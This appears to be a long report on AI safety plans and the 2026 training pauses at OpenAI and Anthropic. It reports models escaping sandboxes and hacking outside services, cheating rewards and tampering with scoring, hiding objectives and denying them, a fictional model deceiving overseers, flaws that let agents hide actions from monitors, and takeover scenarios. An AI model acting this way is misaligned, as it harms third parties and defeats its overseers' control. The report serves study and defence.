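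Clymer's preparation period is probably over, at least at Anthropic. If Cotra's estimate of the speed-up in research labour is even roughly right, AI has meaningfully accelerated Anthropic's software research, so Clymer's rule of racing ahead no longer applies there. Under his plan, Magma would now be spending its resources on using AI for safety, with whatever security it had managed to prepare.

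Hobbhahn's forecasts have held up fairly well. He expected that in 2026 AI systems would reliably complete machine-learning engineering tasks that take a person eight hours. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. Completing half is well short of reliable, but in May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were no longer dependable. His pessimism about governments also looks justified so far. California turned some voluntary commitments into law, as he had thought possible, and no major treaty followed.

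One reader argued that this pessimism left out some of the most useful preparation. If governments did react, somebody would need demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, people who had practised explaining the risks to senior officials, and finished proposals for a national or international project. The reader also wanted the second- and third-place companies to decide beforehand what they would do if the leader pulled far ahead. Hobbhahn welcomed the idea and hoped someone would write such a plan in detail.

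Bowman worried most about the lack of outside judgement of safety claims, and that gap has narrowed a little. METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic show that a company can admit independent assessors and let them publish a conclusion it may not like. But the assessors still needed Anthropic's permission to enter, and they had no power to stop a model.

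## A month-by-month plan for a developer with a short lead

The three checklists include little about how far a company's leaders or its government would go for safety. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) starts from that question. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get safe work out of AI systems nobody can fully trust. He describes five plans, each for a different level of political will and therefore a different amount of time.

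| Plan | Who acts | Time gained for safety | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in close international cooperation | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety while capability rises slowly |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Fast safety work, then a quick and perhaps makeshift handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little or none | Getting research out of the models with limited compute |
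| E | Almost nobody | None | Building political will |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He thinks most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, where a company's own staff and leaders matter most.

Plan C is the short safety window that one company can create by itself. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen detail it in a roadmap that accompanies AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The roadmap is for a much less fortunate world, in which a responsible company leads by 1 to 12 months. Its managers will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, including slowing down for several months, but they lean towards going ahead. Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a very rough draft. According to the Japanese site Timewell, the project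 was still updating the scenario's supplements in late September.

### The four phases

Greenblatt and Larsen set no dates. Most phases begin when the company's models reach a certain level of ability, so the company can't know long in advance when those phases will start.

The preparation phase lasts until AI triples research labour at the company, or until it can do nearly everything a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025. Until then, the models are too weak to threaten humanity directly or to transform safety research. Cotra estimates that Anthropic has already left this phase.

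The next phase, "mitigation and elicitation", lasts until the pause. Scheming is now a serious concern because a scheming model could do great harm without safeguards, but the models can also do a lot of useful safety work. The company keeps building stronger models but uses them only under control measures like those on Bowman's list. It also works on elicitation, which means getting a model to use its abilities on the work people want done. Some of the AI labour goes into lengthening the window. For instance, models could help design technology to verify an international agreement, and demonstrations of their abilities might persuade officials to grant more time.

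During this phase the company may catch a model scheming. Greenblatt and Larsen would have it tell the public, reconsider how it is using the model, and keep records good enough to convince rivals and foreign governments that it did not stage the incident. Ideally, the company would also keep its AIs from finding out that it had caught them. Training the model out of the behaviour may just teach it to avoid detection, so they would consider this only in a desperate rush, or if the company had several other ways of detecting scheming that the training would leave intact. They also warn that even good evidence may not persuade a government to act, in which case the company might catch its models scheming repeatedly and still feel compelled to use them.

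During the pause, the company stops raising general capability and spends most of its lead making its models fit to take over. The pause ends with the handoff, after which AIs do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, handle outside threats, and make the strategic decisions.

After the handoff, the people in the company no longer need a strategy, but the AIs still have competitors. If the AIs find a way to align far more capable systems that takes little extra time or compute, they can share it, and competitors will have good reason to use it. If the method takes a lot of either, competitors in a hurry will ignore it. The AIs would then have to stay ahead of them, get governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. Greenblatt and Larsen count a world takeover by the leading company as a form of sabotage, which suggests that some successful outcomes could be very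 bad.

### Why the pause starts at Min-Handoff

A Min-Handoff model has enough general ability for a handoff to work, as long as the company also makes it trustworthy and improves a few narrow skills. With that work, it can at least automate AI research and ongoing safety research.

The threshold does not correspond to any particular gain in productivity. Larsen's 80% range for the speed-up of AI research at Min-Handoff runs from 5 to 100 times, and he is unsure even of that. Models tend to be worse at work that is hard to check, which includes much of the conceptual side of safety research, so a model might speed up capability research enormously before it could take over safety research. A company that used only its own productivity to decide when to stop could stop far too early or far too late.

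The reason to wait until this point is the same as for any late window, and it holds only if the danger before the threshold is fairly small compared with the danger beyond it. Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some risk of losing control on the way to Min-Handoff in exchange for more time there.

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026, Greenblatt explains why the company should not build much more capable models before the handoff. More capable models are more likely to scheme, harder to oversee and more dangerous if stolen. They would also work faster, but he thinks this would help little, because people already need at least a few months to make the handoff safe. A year's worth of human work takes about 18 days at 20 times human speed and less than a day at 500 times, so the faster model saves about two and a half weeks. After the handoff,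 the AIs can decide for themselves whether they need a more capable successor, and can give the question more human-equivalent time than people could.

The company might pause earlier if its safeguards could not contain models as capable as Min-Handoff, or if its lead were long enough for two pauses. Poor security could also be a reason to slow down early. If Chinese developers advance mostly by using stolen American models and algorithms, a slowdown at the American company also slows them down, so the company loses almost none of its lead. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that the company could then move only as fast as China would have moved by default.

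The company might delay stopping if more capable models would speed up the preparations for handoff. The authors doubt they would, because human checking would still be the bottleneck. Continuing would also be justified if the company had reliable protection against scheming at higher levels of capability, or if it had an alternative to handoff that needed stronger AI. If the company's managers refuse to stop, its safety team may have to wait for better models just to finish the basic research in time.

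The argument's weakest point is that a safe level of capability for handoff may not exist. Human experts learn a new field from very little data. If a model needs the same skill before people can hand over to it, it could apply that skill to far more data than any person sees in a lifetime and quickly become superhuman. Greenblatt guesses, without confidence, that a handoff doesn't require such efficient learning. He admits that he has no particular solution if it does, and in that case there might be no calm period at Min-Handoff in which to do the work.

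### How much lead to keep

The company decides how long to pause by weighing what more preparation would achieve against the risk that a competitor overtakes it. It has reason to pause longer if it sees signs of scheming, and more briefly if a rival seems close. Either way, it has to leave some of its lead for the AIs that take over the work.

Greenblatt describes that need as a tax. The AIs must put some effort into making each successor trustworthy as well as more capable, and a reckless competitor skips this. Suppose both sides have the same resources and the competitor would take a month to make a given amount of progress. If trustworthiness takes as much effort as capability, the careful side needs two months to make the same progress, so it needs a one-month lead. If trustworthiness takes ten times as much effort as capability, it needs a ten-month lead. Greenblatt thinks the tax could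 be anywhere from negligible to that tenfold level, though he hopes it will fall as AI labour becomes more plentiful.

He guesses that AIs with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. If a company reserved one month for this, it could pause for three months with a four-month lead, but could not pause at all with a one-month lead, the bottom of the Plan C range. The reserve can be smaller if the AIs can gain time after the handoff, for instance by making agreements with rivals or sharing better alignment methods, but probably nobody will know the right figure when the company has to choose.

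### What an AI must be able to do before people hand over

The AIs don't have to be perfect at the start. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which each generation of AIs is good enough to make the next one more aligned, wiser and more competent. He is fairly sure that something like this exists, but unsure how hard it is to reach.

Redwood Research suggests, as a reasonable target, AIs that match the best human experts in safety research and in judging the wider situation. They should behave about as well as a group of decent safety researchers would in their place. They must accept correction and shutdown through an official channel, and must not seize power for their own ends. They also have to maintain this behavior at a scale no human team has worked at. Greenblatt imagines up to hundreds of thousands of copies running for months at perhaps 50 times human speed, which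 amounts to a decade or two of work for each. He expects most of the difficulty to be in matching the experts for even a month, and less in extending that to ten years.

AI safety experts disagree profoundly, so it is unclear whose judgement an AI should match. Greenblatt answers that many thoughtful researchers have good enough judgement, even though they contradict each other. There would be enough labour to try several approaches at once, he argues, and experiments would settle some of the disputes. He grants that poor judgement could slow the work several-fold, perhaps fivefold. But a developer that hands off the work with one month of lead left could lose that lead to a fivefold slowdown.

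The company will not have time to confirm that its models meet any such standard. It would hand over to the AIs once its best guess was that doing so was better than the alternatives. Greenblatt points out that this can still be extremely risky, because the alternatives get worse as time runs out. A handoff under Plan C would therefore be weak evidence that the AIs were trustworthy.

### Three steps toward a trustworthy handoff

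The technical plan is to turn the handoff into an ordinary engineering problem, in which researchers test a model, improve it and test it again. This works only if the tests accurately predict how the model will behave once it has real responsibility.

A scheming model would behave well in tests and differently afterwards, so the developer must rule out scheming before it can treat its tests as representative. Schemers are hard to study because a competent one avoids being caught. Greenblatt mainly hopes to study stand-ins and see which remedies work on them. The best stand-ins would be models that really scheme, whether their training was realistic or rigged to make scheming likely. Researchers can also train a model to act as they imagine a schemer would, though the results may not carry over to real schemers at all. A third kind of stand-in only shares a relevant feature with scheming.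 In one experiment, for example, a model expressed conservative views only when it was confident that the user was conservative. Greenblatt tentatively assigns half the expected value of this research to models that really scheme, a third to models that only share a feature with schemers, and a sixth to models trained to imitate them.

Tests can mislead even when a model isn't scheming. The model may behave differently, for harmless reasons, when it recognises a test, or it may change as it keeps learning during use. A foreign agency could also plant a hidden loyalty by tampering with the training data, which would be especially serious here because the company is about to put the model in charge.

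**The developer needs good behavioural tests.** After the handoff, the AIs will do work that people cannot check, so the tests have to predict performance on such work. One method uses questions whose answers the testers know and the model does not. Researchers could ask a model to rediscover unpublished results in AI safety, or give it only what people knew in 2005 and judge its ideas about AI strategy with hindsight. They could also ask it to design a rocket that engineers launch without earlier trials. The roadmap has much less detail on alignment tests, which is a serious gap because somebody would have to fill it before or during the pause.

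The company should improve the model without overfitting, which would make the model better at the tests but not at what they are supposed to measure. The company can train on some of the tests and hold back others from different fields to see whether the improvement carries over. It should also prefer methods that researchers have some independent reason to trust, because the work after the handoff will differ from every test.

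In practice the company could not take these steps strictly in order, because it would probably still be unsure whether its models were scheming when it had to start improving them against the tests. Greenblatt would work on both problems at once, because the models may not be scheming, and because improvements in skill are likely to last even if they are. If a model is clearly scheming, he would put most of the effort into the scheming first.

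He expects testing to be "a huge mess" if a company has to do all of it within a few months. Testing depends on human judgement, which AI can't speed up much until people are ready to trust the AI. He thinks having a few years would make it much easier. He and Larsen also expect building the tests and experimental models to be much, perhaps most, of the difficulty. A company that had done this beforehand could spend the pause running and improving its tests, rather than spending much of it writing them.

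Under the roadmap, if the company discovers that a method doesn't work, or that each round of improvement takes too long, it could turn to approaches that need less testing, above all keeping the model's reasoning readable enough that it cannot scheme unnoticed. There is no such fallback if a method fails but everyone believes it worked.

### If a handoff looks too dangerous

If alignment seems too hard, the company might keep humans in control and raise capability to the highest level at which its safeguards still work. Greenblatt and Larsen expect that limit to be above Min-Handoff, but are not certain. The stronger models could then help the company pursue a different solution.

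A developer could try to emulate human brains on computers, so that minds derived from people could work at the speed of AI. Greenblatt estimates, with very little confidence, that this would take three to five years of enormous effort after powerful AI exists and might cost trillions of dollars. That makes it almost hopeless for a company with a lead of 12 months or less. A developer could also use AI to gain a military advantage that gives it more time, but this would need far more support from the US government than Plan C assumes.

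The company could also stop and let others overtake it, which the roadmap calls "self-immolation" and is similar to Clymer's option of self-destruction. It could then pass its safety methods on to whichever developer carried out a handoff. That developer might not use them well, but Greenblatt and Larsen warn that this objection might be suspiciously convenient for the company. They doubt that any chief executive would agree to fall behind, but think it quite plausible that people will later see falling behind as the obviously right choice.

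They think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome, because a few months are not enough to reach a high degree of safety. This is consistent with Greenblatt's figure of more than 90%, which applies only once the AIs have had a good start. Most of the danger would come before that point, or from handing over to AIs that only seem trustworthy.

They also don't expect companies to follow the plan. Companies will probably raise capability past each threshold too quickly, yet put off a deliberate handoff because they want people to stay involved. Control would then pass to the AIs anyway as events moved too fast for people to follow, and nobody would have checked whether the models were ready.

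### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and colleagues had already imagined such a window in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In October 2027, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is about two months ahead of its Chinese rival when the public learns that OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, may be working against its developers. The story then splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and one in which it slows down.

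In the slowdown ending, a committee of company leaders and government officials first cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to exchange thoughts people can't read. Outside researchers join the alignment team and find proof that the model has been deceiving its overseers. OpenBrain shuts it down, returns to older models and trains replacements that reason in readable English. It makes these more capable step by step, and by April 2028, about six months after the alarm, it has a superintelligent model that its staff trust. Meanwhile, the US government makes OpenBrain's domestic rivals give it most of their computing power. An agreement with China follows in the summer.

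In the roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen would stop at a capability level chosen beforehand, whether or not anybody had caught a model scheming. OpenBrain stops because it has caught one, and by then its model is already better at AI research than any person. It then has to give up its best model and return to a weaker one, which the default version of Plan C does not include.

The two also differ on readable reasoning. In the story, restoring it is the main repair, and all later work builds on it. The roadmap works from the assumption that models will by then reason in a form people cannot read, so it puts most of the effort into stand-ins and behavioural tests, with readable reasoning as the most promising fallback. A company whose models still reasoned readably when its pause began could skip some of OpenBrain's retraining.

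Kokotajlo and colleagues call their story highly uncertain, and its six months do not measure how long such work takes. Although the investigators find their proof quickly and the new training method works, the rebuilding takes longer than OpenBrain's two-month lead, and the company stays in the race only because the government gives it more compute. A company following Plan C could not count on that help. Unless its lead were near the top of the range, it would have to discover a scheming model well before the pause to have time to replace it.

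## What OpenAI and Anthropic did with their pauses in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic provided the first real examples of companies pausing AI training. OpenBrain's slowdown is fictional, and the published plans are guesses about what a company would do during a pause. Each company halted parts of its training for between 11 days and several weeks, and Anthropic then postponed the start of its next model by at least six weeks. They stopped after security incidents, or because they wanted better safeguards before a particular new model. Neither stopped at an agreed threshold of transformative AI, and both kept working on other things. The pauses are therefore good evidence of how fast a company can repair its systems under pressure, but much weaker evidence of whether it could prepare a handoff.

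The summer pauses stem from a single incident in July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three break-ins by Claude models.

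### OpenAI's two weeks in August

OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts that the company restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then went through the halted jobs one by one. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. This stage of training rewards a model for completing tasks. The two weeks were over by the time OpenAI announced this on 18 August.

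Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued throughout. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many jobs involving hacking research or Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing for release, were still on hold in mid-August. Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment at OpenAI, as saying, "We are very far from everything running back to normal."

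Much of OpenAI's work was engineering. It required model-written code to run in a stronger sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems. Engineers rearranged the network so that a single break-in would not open a route to the internet, and removed shared services that an intruder could exploit. Moving every job into the new environments took longer than two weeks, so OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first.

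OpenAI also extended its monitoring, using a design close to the one Hobbhahn had proposed. Probes run at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the job unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. OpenAI was extending a system that already monitored its coding agents and largest training runs, which probably explains much of how quickly it did this.

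Any improvement in alignment is harder to attribute to the pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model facing very hard tasks could break into the surrounding systems instead of solving them. With its usual safeguards off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra might have behaved this way because it recognised the test. OpenAI also attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which began with pre-training, and the two-week pause would have been too short for those.

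OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

### Eleven more days in September

About three weeks after that restart, a model in training used a configuration error to get out of an environment that should have been offline, and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again.

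OpenAI's August repairs reduced the connections through which a model might reach the internet but kept some for logging, metrics and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. During the September pause, OpenAI used a vast amount of compute to run AI agents that tried to break out, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every one of those services. According to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, its agents had escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, but it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. One of the vulnerabilities was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web's software uses.

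OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. Its condition for resuming was that frontier models would train without internet access until it had adequate safeguards against unapproved actions online. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this as building an offline world for the models. OpenAI could restart after 11 days because it removed the dangerous access. Making that access safe is harder, and OpenAI gave no date for finishing that work.

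AI agents did much of the searching for holes, which suits them because the results are easy to check. If an agent reaches the internet, it has found a hole, and nobody has to judge whether its argument is sound. Much of the alignment research on the published lists is harder to check.

### Anthropic's spring freeze and summer pause

After the break-ins, Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running hacking tests on its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused reinforcement learning for several weeks in the riskier environments (an environment is a set of tasks and scoring rules that a model trains on). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff meanwhile built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. They also searched records of recent internal tests and found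 misconfigurations that models had used, but no resulting damage outside. They moved high-risk internal tests into stronger sandboxes.

By 31 August, the tests and most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some environments remained paused pending human review, and others pending a better classifier.

Anthropic took longer to find out why the models had broken in. A month after reporting the break-ins, it still did not know to what extent the models had realised they were on the real internet. It suspected that they had explained away the evidence so they could keep believing they were in a simulation, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It planned an independent review with METR.

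Anthropic had made some progress on possible causes. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's released models did nothing as severe in the same simulations. Anthropic concluded that cheating in training can make a model willing to do harm for the sake of a task, but it does not think cheating was the only cause of the incidents.

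In spring 2026, Anthropic's teams were producing training environments faster than anyone could check them. Some training runs had also accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the whole system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after someone had fixed them. Some flawed environments still got through later, partly because reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

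Anthropic began a company-wide security drive the same month. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with access to model weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

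The drive largely overlooked the tests that outside organisations ran, and the July break-ins happened in those tests. OpenAI had a similar problem with the connections it left open in August. Both companies finished most of what they had listed, but the next incident came through something they had left off the list or judged tolerable. A short pause leaves little time to discover such omissions, which is a good reason to have somebody attack the defences before the pause starts.

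### What Amodei wanted the time for

In September Amodei answered the question he had raised about the 2023 pause letter. He wrote that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Without that time, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

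His remedy, "pacing", would let training continue. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify them.

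A single company cannot delay for a year or two without losing its competitive position. The longest delay Anthropic claims is four months, during which it held back Mythos, its most capable model at the time. Amodei cited this delay in October to defend the company's record, as *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports. Anthropic was withholding a finished model from customers, which is different from stopping work on the next one.

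### The delay from November to January

Amodei announced the pre-training delay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the full paragraph in which he announced it. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than the company had at the time. No incident prompted the decision.

Press accounts differ on what Anthropic delayed. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) says Anthropic delayed a model's release by six weeks, but Amodei's paragraph refers to the start of pre-training. Separately, Anthropic had held back the general release of some new models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and had limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

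Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the fullest account of the work. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, a number Amodei considered typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. The number is hard to interpret without knowing when Anthropic found the problems, and many of the repairs may date from before the delay. Interpreting it also requires knowing how serious the problems were, since a single configuration error was enough to cause OpenAI's September incident.

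Anthropic set up highly restricted computing clusters that make the weights of its most sensitive models harder to steal. Mynavi News reports that using the clusters is becoming mandatory for those models. In the spring, Anthropic wrote in its safety roadmap that it doubted fully isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. The new clusters may not be fully isolated, so they don't disprove that. Anthropic still has to move more of its research into such environments. It is also replacing some outside software with its own, which Claude helps write.

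Finally, Anthropic is revising its pre-training data and reinforcement learning environments to improve alignment. Before adopting major new algorithms, it is also assessing whether they are safe and whether people could still monitor a model that used them. This work is the best argument for the timing of the delay, because a company can add a monitor to a finished model, but changing the pre-training data means repeating the most expensive stage of training. Anthropic has not said how much of the data it will have revised by January.

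Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Anthropic has also kept releasing products, including recent updates to its top models, Mythos and Fable, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

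### Fourteen days or sixty to ninety

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period starts when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Staff can still use the model for security, alignment and safety work once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. In effect, safety researchers get the best model up to two weeks before capability researchers do. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company calls the measure experimental and may lengthen the period later.

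Amodei wants a legal period of 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities, and the responsible agency could extend it. OpenAI widened its monitoring and rebuilt part of its defences in two weeks, so 14 days may be enough to test a new model and connect it to existing monitors. Anthropic could not explain its models' behaviour in a month. A period of 60 to 90 days is about as long as Anthropic's spring security drive, and would leave time to investigate a worrying result and perhaps to retrain the model.

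The exemption for safety work will be hard to apply. Engineers who use a new model to repair environments that reward cheating are doing alignment work, but the repaired environments may also make the next model more capable.

### Finished, started and confirmed

| Item | Time taken | Finished or only begun | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: stronger sandboxes and wider monitoring | Two weeks before most of the paused training resumed; largest run held until 28 August | Partly finished; some runs still on hold on 1 September | OpenAI only |
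| OpenAI: search for escape routes and offline training | 11 days | Finished enough to resume; safe internet access still to come | OpenAI; Brotli's maintainers published a record of that flaw |
| Anthropic: rebuilt reinforcement learning environments | About a month | Finished, though flawed environments still got through | Anthropic only |
| Anthropic: spring security drive | April to early summer | Mostly finished | Anthropic only |
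| Anthropic: safer hacking tests | About a month at most | First measures finished; tests resumed | Anthropic only |
| Anthropic: safeguards for riskier training | Several weeks | Mostly finished; some environments still paused on 31 August | Anthropic only |
| Anthropic: explanation of the July break-ins | More than a month | Only begun by 31 August | Anthropic; METR review planned |
| Anthropic: 18,000 security problems | Not stated | Anthropic says it has fixed them | Anthropic only |
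| Anthropic: restricted clusters | Not stated | In use for the most sensitive models; more research still to move | Anthropic only |
| Anthropic: transfer of staff to safety | A few months so far | Dozens moved; more than 100 moving | Anthropic only |
| Anthropic: revised training data | Not stated | Only begun | Anthropic only |
| Anthropic: 14-day waiting period | Not applicable | Trial announced | Nobody outside yet |

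The companies finished work fastest where they already had the tools and could recognise success. After a month, they had only preliminary answers to questions that required understanding a model's motives. None of the items amounts to the set of tests Greenblatt wants before a handoff.

### How outsiders could check a pause

Almost everything in the last column relies on the companies' own statements. The software blog Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and nobody outside will see when pre-training starts. Anthropic will also decide for itself whether it is satisfied in January. The blog accepts that the schedule did change, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the prospectus cannot show that the delay held Anthropic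 back. One of StanislavKrym's readers suggested that Anthropic might have finished pre-training some models and planned to spend the next months on later stages anyway.

Other readers thought a sham was unlikely. One expected an employee would expose it, and another pointed to the researchers who had moved off capability work. A transfer of more than 100 people is harder to fake than a date on a private schedule, but it doesn't show how much capability work the company gave up, because AI now does a growing share of that work.

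The public also learns about pauses late. In mid-August Anthropic said that no pause on its most capable models was necessary if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It was probably holding back part of its reinforcement learning then, but disclosed this only at the end of the month. Until that disclosure, a rival deciding whether to slow down too could not have taken this into account. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

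Embedded evaluators could close some of this gap. Amodei wants them to check whether a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. CyberScoop names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as the evaluators now inside Anthropic. If they could see the schedule of computing jobs, they could confirm when pre-training began and which projects used a new model during its first 14 days. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts as capability research, but nobody has committed to checking the 14-day period or publishing a log.

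According to thezvi, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has so far given evaluators access to everything an employee could see, because both have trade secrets to protect. Partial access has still been useful. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

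Amodei wants a law that would require embedded evaluators and let regulators block training when the risk is unacceptable. He wrote in the November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". For now, that warning also applies to Anthropic's decision in January.

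## Alignment audits and interpretability: what they could establish in months

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rebuilt much of their security within weeks, yet Anthropic still could not explain why its models had broken into real companies. Alignment audits are meant to answer such questions, and how long one takes depends on what the auditors hope to establish. Checking whether a model has a familiar problem, such as cheating on its tasks, is easiest. Explaining why a model did something strange is harder, and showing that it has no hidden aim is harder still. In a few months, a developer could find many of the known problems it looks for and explain some of them. No existing method could show that a frontier model has no hidden aim, however much time the developer had.

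### How an audit runs

Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released in September 2026, is a good example. The model's *System Card*, the safety document that accompanies its release, describes most of the audit's steps.

The work starts while the model is still in training. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, read samples of the training episodes and flagged those in which Mythos 5.1 looked for answers or hidden tests outside the materials for its task. On tasks shared by recent models, each model tried this in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes. The attempts rarely succeeded. In a large family of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Other classifiers screened for false reports about finished work and for misuse of passwords.

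Auditors then test how the model behaves in situations where it could do harm, and automated agents let them do this on a large scale. Anthropic gives an investigator model one of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten, and tells it to probe the model being tested. The investigator can write that model's system prompt, play the user, make up the results of its tool calls, and write parts of its replies. It can also rewind a conversation and try again. Some sessions use real tools on isolated computers, with copies of Anthropic's own code. A judge model scores every session on several dozen kinds of behaviour.

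Anthropic runs about 4,100 audit sessions for each model. The scores depend heavily on the choice of scenarios, so they are mainly useful for comparing models. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, partly because it more often accepted a user's unverifiable claim to have permission for something harmful. An older Claude model, Mythos 5, acted as both investigator and judge, and it may share some of the blind spots of the model it was judging.

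Auditors next look inside the model. A language model represents ideas as patterns of activity across its artificial neurons, and most neurons are involved in many unrelated ideas. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites this activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise. To find the features for deception, for example, Anthropic compares the model's activity on pairs of texts that differ mainly in whether they involve deception. Auditors can then check when those features are active, and strengthen or suppress them to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

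Finally, staff write an assessment of what the evidence supports, and outside testers may add their own. The outside testers usually have little time. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days, spent them on five tasks that measured the model's research ability, and did not assess alignment. Staff are short of time too. When Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview review its alignment report on Claude Opus 4.7, the model wrote that the staff had worked under time pressure and left some things unexplained.

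### Three days to find a planted aim

Anthropic ran the first timed test of an alignment audit in early 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. A red team gave a model a hidden objective, and blue teams had to find it.

The aim was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even where they scored answers wrongly. The red team first trained the model on invented documents about 52 such mistakes, such as scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them and to deny having this aim. The model also exploited mistakes that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a set of habits.

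Four teams had three days each. Three of them could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only converse with the model, as a customer would, and failed. *The Urgency of Interpretability* reports that interpretability tools helped some of the successful teams. It also helped to have the model write in a voice other than the assistant's, because the red team had trained it to hide the aim only when writing as the assistant.

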